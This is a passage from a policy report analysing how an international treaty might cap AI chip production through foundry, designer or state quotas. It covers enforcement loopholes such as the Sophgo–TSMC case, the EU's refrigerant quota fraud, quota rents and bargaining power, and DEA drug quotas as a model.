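The treaty could reduce this incentive by setting the definition's threshold low, so that a chip below it was of little use, and by counting each chip above it in proportion to its TPP. It would also need a way to check that a designer's changes were permanent. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. Governments would also have to be able to amend the definition quickly. The United States took about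 ten months to fix a rule it controlled alone, and a council that decides by consensus would probably take longer.

### Sophgo's order at TSMC

The best-documented deception of a foundry involved a false customer. From September 2020, US rules prevented TSMC from supplying Huawei. Sophgo, a little-known Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, later ordered a computing die on one of TSMC's 7-nanometre processes. The die matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator.

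This came to light in autumn 2024, when an outside firm, Canada's TechInsights, took apart a 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that TSMC denied having delivered anything to Huawei after September 2020, and that Huawei denied ever having launched the 910B.

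Estimates of the number of dies vary. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, all of which had reached Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the number Huawei received at more than 2.9 million, and TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* repeats a Reuters figure of nearly 3 million. An Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The dies would therefore have been enough for

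2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000

working accelerators on the lower estimate, and about 1.1 million on SemiAnalysis's. Huawei was on course to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, so the order could have supplied more than a year of production. In October 2025 TechInsights was still finding TSMC's dies in 910Cs, alongside parts from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

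The US government put Sophgo on its export blacklist in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which would be unusually high. Cao (2025) wrote in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end. The news came at a delicate time, days after President Trump had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods (South China Morning Post, *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*). By late November 2026, two years after the discovery, there was no public report of a charge or a settlement.

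Since the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion penalty would imply that TSMC received at least $500 million. Spread over 2.9 million dies, that is about $170 each, a small fraction of an accelerator's value. Huawei gained far more from the deception than TSMC did.

TSMC's culpability is disputed. Tom's Hardware points out that a foundry cannot tell from a design who created it or who will use it, but argues that a die with tens of billions of transistors from such an obscure company should have raised suspicion. TSMC has since become more careful and dropped another customer, Singapore's PowerAIR, over similar concerns. It still warns that it could face penalties if its business partners break export rules (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*).

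Sophgo's false identity would have mattered much less under a foundry quota. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made, and if it classed the die as an AI chip, every wafer would have counted against its quota, whoever the customer was. A customer could get round a foundry quota only by lying about the chip, for example by describing an accelerator as a network processor. The November 2026 export rule makes this harder by preventing foundries from relying on the specifications a customer gives them (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). TSMC has reportedly held back several shipments while it checks them, including some for designers outside China, though the company has not confirmed this (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026).

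Inspectors could buy accelerators and open them to see whose dies are inside, as TechInsights did. This works only for chips on the market. If a cloud company disguised an in-house accelerator and kept it in its own data centres, inspectors would have to take a sample from the racks.

### Designers under several names

A designer quota would be more vulnerable to a case like Sophgo's, because the register would have charged the dies to Sophgo rather than Huawei. But TSMC would have refused the order unless Sophgo had its own allowance. A designer that wanted more chips would therefore need to control other companies that held quota, and the cheapest way to do that would be to set up a company and apply for a share of the reserve for newcomers.

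If ten new designers share the earlier hypothetical reserve of 105,000 accelerators equally, each gets 10,500. If one of them applies through 30 companies instead of one, there are 39 applicants, and each gets about 2,700. That designer now has about 81,000 accelerators, and the other nine have fewer than 25,000 between them. World output has not changed, so this kind of fraud would hurt competitors more than it would weaken the cap.

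Designers could also exceed the cap itself by placing extra orders with a foundry that does not report to the register. A treaty member could ban its companies from using such a foundry, but would struggle to prove that a foreign affiliate had ordered chips for its parent company.

### The EU's refrigerant quotas

The European Union has already had this problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are powerful greenhouse gases. Since 2015 the EU has limited how much companies may put on its market, measuring each gas by the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Producers and importers hold the quotas. The EU gave them most of the total free, based on their past sales, and put about 11% into a reserve that newcomers could also use.

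A company could claim part of the reserve just by declaring that it intended to sell HFCs. It could then sell them at EU prices, which the quota had raised to several times world prices. At first 78 established companies held quotas based on their past business. In 2017 there were also 579 newcomers. A 2020 European Commission decision listed 1,386 companies, according to the trade site Refindustry, and more were expected to apply as new entrants. Newcomers could become established holders because the Commission recalculated the shares every three years from recent sales.

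Many of these companies had no previous connection with the gas trade, and some owners registered several. According to ECOS's *Strengthening the F Gas Regulation* (2020), the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin listed 29 new entrants across Europe between 2015 and 2017, presumably its own affiliates. Splitting also helped companies avoid audits, since only those above a certain size had to have their reports independently verified, and in 2021 about 80% of holders were below that size.

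Other traders imported gas without a quota. In 2018, trade data showed imports equivalent to 119 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but companies reported only 111.8 million, about 6% less, according to *F-Gas Regulation Revision*. An industry group put illegal imports at up to 33% of the legal quota, the trade site Cooling Post reports. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every discrepancy in the trade statistics as smuggling, and the group's members would profit from a crackdown.

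Customs officers could not easily stop this. They recorded HFCs in kilograms while the quotas were in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody had to compare the quota registry with customs data, according to UNEP's *International special issue 2019-20*. In some member states, smugglers risked fines much smaller than their profits. The EU could reduce a company's later quota if it exceeded its limit, but the industry group argued that the company could simply close.

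The Commission tightened the registration rules in 2019, and by 2021 the number of holders had fallen by a third. In 2024 the European Union adopted a stricter regulation. Companies now pay for their quotas, and only genuine traders may register. Businesses with the same ultimate owner count as one, and only one company can register at each address. The regulation also connects the registry to the EU's customs systems so that officers can check each shipment, and it protects whistleblowers.

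Despite the fraud, the quota reduced HFC use. Legal supply fell by 47% between 2015 and 2019, measured by warming effect. Even if smugglers had added a third to the legal supply in 2019, the total would still have been about 30% lower than in 2015.

AI chip quotas would be less vulnerable to unrecorded imports because nearly all accelerators come from two foundries, where inspectors could count them. Shell companies would be as much of a risk as they were in Europe, especially if the reserve were free. A treaty could include the common-ownership rule and the charge for quota from the start, but regulators would also need to know who really owned each applicant. Sophgo's link to Huawei, for example, stayed hidden until someone opened the finished product.

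### Governments checking their own companies

A government with a national quota would be responsible for finding breaches that benefit it through extra tax revenue, jobs and computing power. If its inspectors found that domestic companies had exceeded the quota, the government would have to punish them and admit to the other members that it had broken the treaty. It might find it easier to give the inspectors a small budget and not investigate closely. OPEC members that overproduced and European governments that issued too many carbon allowances had similar incentives.

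Export controls suggest how much enforcement to expect even when a government wants to stop the trade. In early 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all US exports of sensitive technology, according to CSIS. The bureau began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, in 2024. It did not request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025 or visit the company until June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The department replied by citing the investigation and record penalties in other cases, but in November 2026 it announced no charges against Megaspeed.

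Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, still does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Its economy minister told Bloomberg in October 2026 that this would change but gave no date (Asianet Newsable). Prosecutors have had to charge suspected smugglers with other offences, such as falsifying documents, according to Wexler's *Taiwan weighs making AI chip exports to all of China a crime*.

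In these cases the chips were going to a rival. Under a production quota, American officials would be looking for extra chips that American companies wanted to use at home, and they would probably look less hard. Foundry and designer quotas would have the same problem, because national governments would have to enforce them too. But if TSMC exceeded its own quota, the company would have broken a limit and Taiwan would not, so Taiwan's government could punish TSMC and would have a little more reason to report the excess.

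### Military exemptions

A government might also claim that some of its chips are for the armed forces and should not count. The EU's refrigerant rules have a similar exemption for gas for military equipment, but only if the container's label says the gas is solely for that purpose.

A label would be much less useful on an AI chip. The same accelerator can run a weapons simulation or train a commercial model, and inspectors could not enter a military data centre to see which it was doing. If a government with a quota of 600,000 chips declared another 100,000 to be military, its companies could make 700,000, and nobody outside the country could check where the extra ones went.

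Nuclear inspections have a similar loophole. The standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it in, for example, a submarine reactor. No state has done so, but Australia and Brazil plan to build or buy nuclear-powered submarines and have been negotiating arrangements with the agency.

A chip treaty could keep military sites closed to inspectors without exempting military chips from the quota. Military accelerators come off the same packaging lines as civilian ones, so inspectors could count them there without learning where they went. The armed forces would then have to compete with companies for part of the national quota. If governments refused this, the treaty could set a fixed military allowance for each country and include it in the world total. A military exemption would also be available under a foundry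 or designer quota, but a state that held its own quota could decide for itself which orders were military.

### Inspection by a rival

If the United States and China inspected each other's factories, each side's inspectors would work for a government that loses when the other cheats. A Chinese inspector who found uncounted accelerators in Arizona would be helping China, whereas an American inspector who found them might create a problem for Washington. To use invented figures, suppose domestic inspectors would find and report an excess one time in ten, and a rival's inspectors eight times in ten. With the $60,000 fine from the first example, a designer's expected penalty per chip would rise from $6,000 to $48,000, well above its profit of $20,000.

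That calculation assumes someone imposes the fine. Foreign inspectors can report an excess, but the company's own government would have to act on it. The report would at least make it hard for the government to claim ignorance, and the other members could respond by withholding lithography machines or leaving the treaty.

Rivals might invent violations to embarrass each other. Mixed teams would reduce this risk, because an inspector from a third country could confirm or dispute what the others reported.

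Inspectors can also lose access when relations deteriorate. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Each side could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but a chip treaty would lose most of its information as soon as inspections stopped, because satellites cannot count the accelerators inside a packaging plant.

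Finally, two rival states might tolerate each other's violations. If the United States and China both wanted more chips than their quotas allowed, each could overlook the other's excess in return for the same treatment. Smaller members could not know about this unless they had their own inspectors in both countries.

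## Who would gain money and bargaining power?

A cap on AI chips would raise their price, because buyers would be competing for fewer of them. The extra profit this creates is called the quota rent. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make, including a normal profit for every company involved, and many companies compete to sell it. At that price buyers want 4.1 million a year. For every 100,000 fewer on sale, the price that clears the market rises by $1,000. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later examples.)

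Without a cap, competition keeps the price at $10,000. Under the cap of 2.1 million from the earlier examples, the price rises to $30,000 while the cost stays the same, so the rent is

($30,000 − $10,000) × 2.1 million = $42 billion a year.

Buyers lose another $20 billion because the cap leaves them without 2 million accelerators that would have been worth, on average, $10,000 more to them than they cost. Nobody else gains that $20 billion, and governments would have to justify the loss by the danger the cap averts.

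In a competitive market, the price of a chip is $30,000 whoever holds the quota, because the number of chips and the buyers are the same. If foundries hold it, designers bid against each other for production, and the foundries can charge $20,000 more than usual. If designers hold it, foundries compete for their orders at the usual price and the designers keep the $20,000. If a government sells permits, companies will pay up to $20,000 for each. The economists Krugman and Wells compare a quota to a sales tax whose proceeds go to the licence holders instead of the government.

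Companies may also waste the rent while competing for it, for example by overproducing to raise their baseline. According to *Import Quotas*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, such efforts, along with lobbying and bribery, could cost as much as the licences are worth.

Foreign exporters have often received the rent from American import quotas, as Japan's memory makers did from the price floors of 1986. Macmillan puts these rents at $7 billion to $17 billion a year in the mid-1980s. A government may let foreign exporters keep the rent because this makes their countries less likely to retaliate. The rent from a chip quota could similarly be used to pay a country that would otherwise refuse to sign.

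### When only a few companies compete

The result that the price doesn't depend on who holds the quota assumes many competing sellers, but four designers are expected to ship 84% of high-end accelerators in 2027. In the extreme case, a single designer would restrict its own sales. With the invented figures above, its profit would be highest at 2.05 million accelerators, sold for $30,500 each, so a cap of 2.1 million would not affect it and a permit would be worth nothing. The designer would already make $42 billion of extra profit without a quota.

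Market power can also prevent a government from collecting the rent. Suppose it sold the permits to cloud companies, which needed one for every chip they bought. A dominant designer could raise its price to $30,000, leaving them no reason to pay for permits. Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, found that selling import licences raises nothing when a foreign monopolist supplies the goods and can charge a different price in each country. Even when traders can resell the goods across borders, selling licences raises nothing if the quota is close to what the country would have imported anyway. An earlier working paper with the same main title, Krishna (1988), reached a similar result for a few competing foreign sellers, unless the quota was quite restrictive.

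The size of the cap affects revenue as well as safety. If a government sold permits to buyers, a cap that only slowed growth might raise almost no money, while one near replacement level would probably make the permits valuable.

The choice of holder can affect more than who gets the money. Krishna and Tan found such wider effects when importers of a good turn out to differ from one another. AI chip companies already differ a great deal, and giving a quota to a weaker designer could result in worse chips unless that designer sold its permits.

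### Bargaining over one accelerator

When only a few companies can make a chip, the quota holder's share of the gains depends on what it could do if negotiations failed. Suppose the leading designer and the leading foundry can together make an accelerator worth $30,000 more to its buyer than it costs to make. If the leading foundry worked with a rival designer, this surplus would fall to $22,000, because buyers prefer the leading designer's chips. If the leading designer used a rival foundry, the surplus would fall to $24,000, because yields would be lower.

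If the foundry holds the quota, it can threaten to use the permit for the rival designer's chip. The rival has no permit of its own and would rather accept a tiny profit than nothing, so the foundry can secure at least $22,000. That leaves $8,000 for the foundry and the leading designer to negotiate over. If they split it equally, the foundry gets $26,000 and the leading designer $4,000.

If the designer holds the quota, it can threaten to take its permit to the rival foundry, which has idle production lines and would accept almost any price above its costs. The designer can therefore secure at least $24,000. If it splits the other $6,000 equally with the leading foundry, the designer gets $27,000 and the foundry gets $3,000.

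A state could instead auction the permit to the two designers. If the rival foundry is $6,000 worse for both designers, each knows that the leading foundry will keep $3,000. The rival designer would then bid up to $19,000, and the leading designer would win by bidding slightly more. The treasury would get about $19,000, the leading designer $8,000 and the foundry $3,000.

The example assumes that both rivals have spare capacity, that memory makers and other suppliers charge their usual prices, and that the companies make a single deal. The equal splits are arbitrary, but the $22,000 and $24,000 minimums do not depend on them.

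The designer's minimum depends on having another foundry to go to. Without one, neither the designer holding the quota nor the leading foundry could earn anything from the permit unless they reached an agreement. An equal split would give each of them $15,000. The table compares the two situations.

| Quota holder | Rival foundry? | Leading foundry | Leading designer | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
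| Foundry | Yes | $26,000 | $4,000 | 0 |
| Designer | Yes | $3,000 | $27,000 | 0 |
| State, by auction | Yes | $3,000 | $8,000 | $19,000 |
| Foundry | No | $26,000 | $4,000 | 0 |
| Designer | No | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| State, by auction | No | $15,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |

A foundry without competitors would take half the surplus without holding a quota or paying for one. Designers would expect to lose that half, so they would bid less at the auction and the treasury would collect less. The designer might get even less than half, because if negotiations with Nvidia failed, TSMC would still have orders from Google and Amazon, while Nvidia would have no chips to sell.

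For now, the market looks more like the case without a rival foundry. In June 2026, *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full* (Chen, 2026) described reports that some of Google's TPU production could move to Intel and that Samsung could make some AMD products. These were market rumours, and analysts quoted by udn doubted a similar one about Apple, predicting that it would not use Intel even for older products. Moving a design also takes time, because engineers have to adapt it to another company's manufacturing process. A designer's threat to leave TSMC would give it little bargaining power in the first year of a cap, but more if it had already qualified its next chip at Samsung or Intel.

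### Margins and prices today

TSMC's manufacturing capacity is already scarce, so the present market is a rough test of the example. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expected demand to push TSMC's 3-nanometre lines beyond their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and expected the company to need at least two more years to catch up.

TSMC has profited from this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5% a year earlier (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026)). The margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to the start-up of its 2-nanometre process (Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

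TSMC controls the scarce factories, but Nvidia, its largest AI customer, made almost three times as much operating profit. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October. TSMC's operating profit, from all its customers, was $27.4 billion in the quarter to 30 September, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026).

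TSMC's expected price rises for 2027 would do little to change this. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* repeats a *Nikkei Asia* report of 5% to 10% increases, with a further 10% to 15% possible on orders above a customer's original projections. The analysts in udn expected increases of about 10% for AI chips and 5% for consumer products. TSMC is also considering raising CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though the company has not confirmed this.

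In an earlier invented example, a foundry received $2,000 for its work on an accelerator that sold for $30,000. Raising the foundry's price by 25% would add only $500, less than 2% of the selling price. By contrast, Sims reports that memory makers have raised prices fivefold since 2025.

A TSMC spokesperson described the company's pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic, according to tportal's *TSMC planira podići cijene čipova do 10 posto*. TSMC may be limiting its prices partly because very high ones would encourage its customers to pay for better factories at Samsung and Intel. A foundry quota would weaken that reason, because Samsung and Intel could not make more AI chips than their own quotas allowed. TSMC's current restraint is therefore a poor guide to what it would charge if it held a quota.

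Nvidia has also kept some prices below what buyers might pay. It is absorbing higher supply costs on existing orders. As a result, it expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% before new prices take effect in its next financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If a cap began while such orders were open, buyers with fixed-price contracts would get part of the rent until the contracts ran out.

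*Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (Jacobs, 2026) describes reports that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and requires cash for any part of an order above it. *台积电调整产能分配机制 客户财务健康度成硬指标* (Eastmoney, 2026) adds that some customers must prepay to secure production capacity. Both rely on unnamed industry sources, and TSMC had not confirmed any new policy by 24 November, according to *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026).

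By the end of October, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It expects to take delivery of $203 billion worth in its 2028 financial year, and may also prepay suppliers to help them expand. A cap that year could leave Nvidia paying for memory and packaging that it had no permits to use, unless its contracts excused it from paying when a government restricted output.

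### Factories with nothing to make

If the cap were well below factory capacity, permits would be scarce rather than production lines. Today a designer with money may still have to wait for TSMC. Under such a cap, TSMC would have empty lines and be looking for chips it was allowed to make.

Packaging would probably suffer most. Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 range from udn's 180,000 wafers a month at year-end to a target of 227,000 reported by Tom's Hardware. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a figure in between. If a cap halved demand for this packaging, some 90,000 to 114,000 wafers of monthly capacity would go unused. TSMC could use it to package more server processors, but phone chips do not normally need CoWoS.

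TSMC would still bear the cost of those lines. It spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News. Because that money is already spent, TSMC would do better to accept any order that covers the cost of materials, power and labour than to leave a machine idle. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Trade Restrictions* describes the same pressure on exporters facing an import quota, who cut their prices to keep their sales. TSMC would have to cut its prices less if its customers could not buy elsewhere.

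TSMC could earn far more if it held the quota itself. Suppose foundries normally make $1,000 of profit per accelerator. Without a cap, they would make $4.1 billion on the 4.1 million accelerators in the first example. Under the cap, they would make at most $2.1 billion if someone else held the quota, but about $44 billion if they held it and competition among designers passed the whole rent to them. Foundries would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for the quota, and designers would have an equally strong reason to oppose them.

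Memory makers would keep more of their power. HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder, so a producer that lost HBM orders could use the freed capacity to make a lot of memory for phones and computers, which is also in short supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could therefore hold out for a better price on the HBM that permitted accelerators still needed. But if all three switched at once, ordinary memory would become cheaper, which would help computer makers and weaken the memory makers' bargaining position.

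### Small designers, cloud companies and other buyers

Small designers of AI chips would be most at risk under a foundry quota. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple already dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. If TSMC could make only a fixed number of AI chips, it would have little reason to use part of its quota on a start-up's product when Nvidia would pay more. It might also favour customers who could prepay. Faisal writes that the reported credit checks most burden makers of custom AI chips, several of which rely on borrowed money.

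A designer quota would protect a small company that already had an allowance, and its permits might be worth more than its chips. The quota would not help a company that was just starting. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that helps other companies design chips, expects about $1 billion in revenue in 2027 from a new US customer's project, starting in the second quarter, according to Jacobs. If that project is an AI chip and the quotas were based on 2026 output, the customer would have to buy permits or get them from a reserve.

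Small designers of non-AI chips could gain. Jacobs reports that Taiwanese design firms are being told to expect wafer prices 10% to more than 20% higher in 2027. If they cannot pass the increase on to customers, their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points, and some would drop products. A cap on AI chips would give TSMC a reason to offer these firms cheaper wafers on its advanced lines. The cap would help them less with older processes, where the research firm TrendForce expects some of the sharpest price rises.

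The effect on cloud companies would depend heavily on whether they design their own chips. Suppose Google had an annual designer quota of 500,000 TPUs, each costing $10,000 to make, while a comparable accelerator sold for $30,000. The quota would be worth $10 billion a year to Google, whether it sold the TPUs or used them itself. Microsoft and Meta, with small quotas for their own designs, would pay much of the markup on their chips to Nvidia or AMD. Under a foundry quota, Google too would have to pay for scarce production, and most of its advantage would pass to TSMC.

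Companies without chips of their own would pay the higher price under all three designs. They are a large group. Tom's Hardware reports that customers other than the largest cloud companies bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, 44% of the total, and that their purchases had almost tripled in a year.

These buyers would also have reason to worry if their supplier was a competitor. Anthropic buys TPUs from Google, which develops rival AI models. With a fixed quota, every TPU Google sold to Anthropic would be one fewer for Google's own research, so Google might refuse even a very high price. TSMC does not develop AI models, so it would not have that reason to refuse. But a foundry could favour a large designer in other ways, much as it may soon be able to choose which customers benefit from its US tariff exemptions.

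A state quota would raise the same problem between countries. If the United States divided its share among American companies, it could require them to serve domestic buyers first. A hospital in Brazil would then have less access to chips than it was willing to pay for, and its complaints to the American officials who made the decision would be unlikely to succeed.

### Taiwan, the United States and China

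Taiwan's government could gain far more from a quota it held itself than from one held by TSMC. Suppose TSMC collected the whole $42 billion. At Taiwan's 20% corporate tax rate, the government would get $8.4 billion in tax. It also owns about 6% of the company, so if TSMC paid out all of the remaining profit, the government's total would be roughly $10 billion. Foreign investors, who own roughly 70% of the shares, would receive more than $23 billion. If Taiwan held the quota and auctioned the permits in a competitive market, its government could keep the full $42 billion.

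Taiwan would gain more bargaining power than money. Chip designers depend on TSMC, so if Taiwan's government could decide whose chips TSMC made, it would have something to offer Washington in return for military or trade support. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and on American machines for its factories, so it could not safely use this power against American companies.

Washington can restrict TSMC's choice of customers no matter who holds the quota. After a new US export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC told Chinese designers it would halt certain orders on 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the designers got a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Without a licence, they are generally limited to 28- and 40-nanometre chips that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

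This would weaken TSMC in negotiations with Nvidia. In the bargaining example, the foundry could secure $22,000 because it could turn to a rival designer. If the only strong rival were Chinese and could not get a licence, the foundry would lose that option, and an equal split would leave it with $15,000. TSMC would still have Google, Amazon and AMD as alternatives. Its quota would be worth more if Washington allowed it to serve more designers.

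American companies would collect most of the rent under a designer quota. In the earlier table of national shares, they designed 1.8 million of the 2.1 million accelerators, so their share of the rent would be $36 billion. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the US government would receive about $7.6 billion of that if companies paid the tax in full.

Chinese designers would gain less from a designer quota. TSMC can no longer freely serve them, so Huawei could not credibly threaten to take its permits to TSMC, and SMIC could claim a large part of the surplus. SMIC would do even better under a foundry quota, because several Chinese companies would compete for its allowance. Beijing could override either outcome by telling SMIC what to charge.

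China's greatest leverage is that it could refuse to join. If other countries' limits on production raised the world price of a chip from $10,000 to $30,000, a Chinese company outside the treaty could earn the extra $20,000 on each comparable chip without limiting its own output. High prices would also help pay for more factories, as they helped South Korean memory makers in the 1980s. The other members might therefore have to offer China a larger share than its past production would justify, or make staying out less profitable in some other way.

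### Auctions, tradable quotas and fair access

An auction would be the most direct way to take the rent from companies. Australia auctioned import quotas for clothing, shoes and cars in the 1980s, and New Zealand held quota auctions too, according to Macmillan. The government should collect the entire rent in a competitive auction, but an auction of AI chip permits might attract only four serious bidders.

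If the bidders agreed to keep their bids low, or if three of them expected to lose to Nvidia, the permits could sell for far less than they were worth. A minimum price would help, but officials would have to estimate the rent to set it. A limit on each company's purchases would protect smaller designers but would sometimes prevent the company with the best chip from making more of it.

It would be better to sell permits to designers than to their customers. A designer would need the permit to make a sale, so raising its chip price would not reduce the permit's value. If governments had to sell to customers, they could share the proceeds with designers. *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* (Krishna 1990) found that giving producers part of the revenue makes them less inclined to raise prices, so the licences regain some value. Voters might not understand, however, why the government was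 giving auction revenue to companies such as Nvidia.

The timing of auctions would matter to companies that plan several years ahead. Nvidia has $390 billion in commitments, of which $321 billion falls after its current financial year. If governments sold permits only one year at a time, a designer might reserve packaging capacity and then lose the auction. Governments could instead sell part of each year's permits two or three years in advance.

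The treaty members could also hold one joint auction and divide the money among themselves. This would give South Korea, the Netherlands and countries that only buy chips a share of the rent without giving them a production quota. The United States and Taiwan would probably object, since national auctions would let them keep more of it.

Tradable quotas would leave the rent with the original holder but let permits move to better designers. In the bargaining example, suppose the rival designer received a permit free. If foundries charged only their costs, the permit would be worth $22,000 to the rival and $30,000 to the leading designer, so both would gain from a sale at $26,000. The rival would earn that $26,000 without making a chip. Governments might accept this to avoid a fight over the first allocation, or they could tax the sale.

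Trading could also let a large designer buy permits just to keep them from its competitors. Fisheries face a similar risk, and Iceland bars any company from holding more than 12% of the total value of its fishing quotas. The same limit on AI chips would force Nvidia and Google to give up more than half of their expected shares. A higher limit, combined with a rule that unused permits expire at the end of the year, would be easier to introduce.

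A fair-access duty would leave the quota with its holder but restrict how the holder used it. Under a foundry quota, TSMC might have to publish its terms and offer them to any qualified designer. Under a designer quota, Google might have to offer outsiders a fixed share of its TPUs. US law has forbidden railways to discriminate unreasonably between customers since 1887. However, a railway can often add another train, while a foundry that had used up its quota would have to turn someone away.

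The duty would therefore have to specify acceptable reasons for refusal. TSMC reportedly considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data centres when it allocates capacity. Both criteria are sensible, since some buyers cannot pay for the chips or have nowhere to run them, but they also favour the largest companies. Regulators could reserve some of the allowance for small customers or hold a lottery among those who met a basic standard.

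Fair access would not make chips cheap unless governments also capped their price, and a cap would create other problems. If the price in the first example were capped at $20,000, buyers would want 3.1 million accelerators, but there would still be only 2.1 million. Buyers who got them could resell them for much more or rent them out at high prices because of the shortage. Nvidia could also recover part of this extra profit by taking a share of its customers' rental income. It already has $32 billion in agreements with smaller cloud companies that give it a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, according to Tom's Hardware. A price cap would therefore have to cover computing time as well as chips.

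## Would quotas at two levels work better than one?

A treaty could give quotas to foundries and designers, so that every AI chip counted against both. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls some medicines this way, limiting how much of a drug companies may produce and how much the next company in the chain may buy. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the DEA as a model for chip quotas, but they mention only its production quotas.

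### One painkiller, three kinds of quota

Hydromorphone is a strong opioid that hospitals inject for severe pain. The DEA first sets an aggregate production quota for it, the most that all US manufacturers together may make in a year. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) sets this at 1,949 kilograms for 2026, to cover medical and research needs, exports and reserve stocks.

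Each plant that makes the active ingredient then gets a manufacturing quota. By law, these quotas may not together exceed the national total. A company that turns the ingredient into tablets or vials needs a procurement quota, which limits how much it may buy. It must certify in writing that each order fits within its unused quota, and the ingredient maker may not fill an order without that certificate.

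The controls begin one step earlier, because ingredient makers produce hydromorphone from oripavine, a controlled substance that comes from poppies. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) illustrates the chain with roughly real national totals and invented quotas for each plant. Two ingredient makers may buy 900 and 1,100 kilograms of oripavine. About 80% of it becomes hydromorphone, so their manufacturing quotas are

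900 × 0.80 = 720 kg and 1,100 × 0.80 = 880 kg.

Of these 1,600 kilograms, three medicine makers may buy 1,460, which leaves 140 for direct export.

Oripavine has its own national total of 45,722 kilograms, because most of it goes into other medicines, such as the overdose antidote naloxone. Similarly, a 3-nanometre wafer may become a phone chip or an accelerator.

### Shortages alongside unused quota

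Hospitals were already short of injectable hydromorphone when the DEA set the 2026 total. The DEA responded to complaints by saying that injections use less than 5% of the quota for each opioid, so a shortage of them does not usually call for a higher total. In November, however, it raised the hydromorphone total. According to Anson in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*, manufacturers had asked for more because of the shortage, and a 142% rise in exports had contributed to it. The DEA proposes to carry the increase into 2027, with a quota 20.8% higher, or about 2,355 kilograms if the percentage refers to the January figure. Injectable drugs often take more than six months to make, so little of the extra quota could reach hospitals before 2027.

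The two levels can also conflict. Brookings finds that drug quotas at one stage of production often don't match those at the next, sometimes within a single plant. If the DEA lets a tablet maker buy more of an ingredient mid-year but leaves the ingredient maker's quota unchanged, total output stays the same. Unused quota expires at the end of the year.

During the shortage of Adderall, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the DEA and the US medicines regulator, the FDA, stressed that manufacturers had used only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022. Brookings responds that quota often goes unused because allocations are late or mismatched, not because manufacturers are unwilling. The 70% figure is consistent with either explanation. Low sales can also lead to low quotas later, because the DEA relies heavily on past sales to set its totals. The DEA disputes that it relies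 too much on past sales, and says it also uses FDA forecasts and current information from manufacturers.

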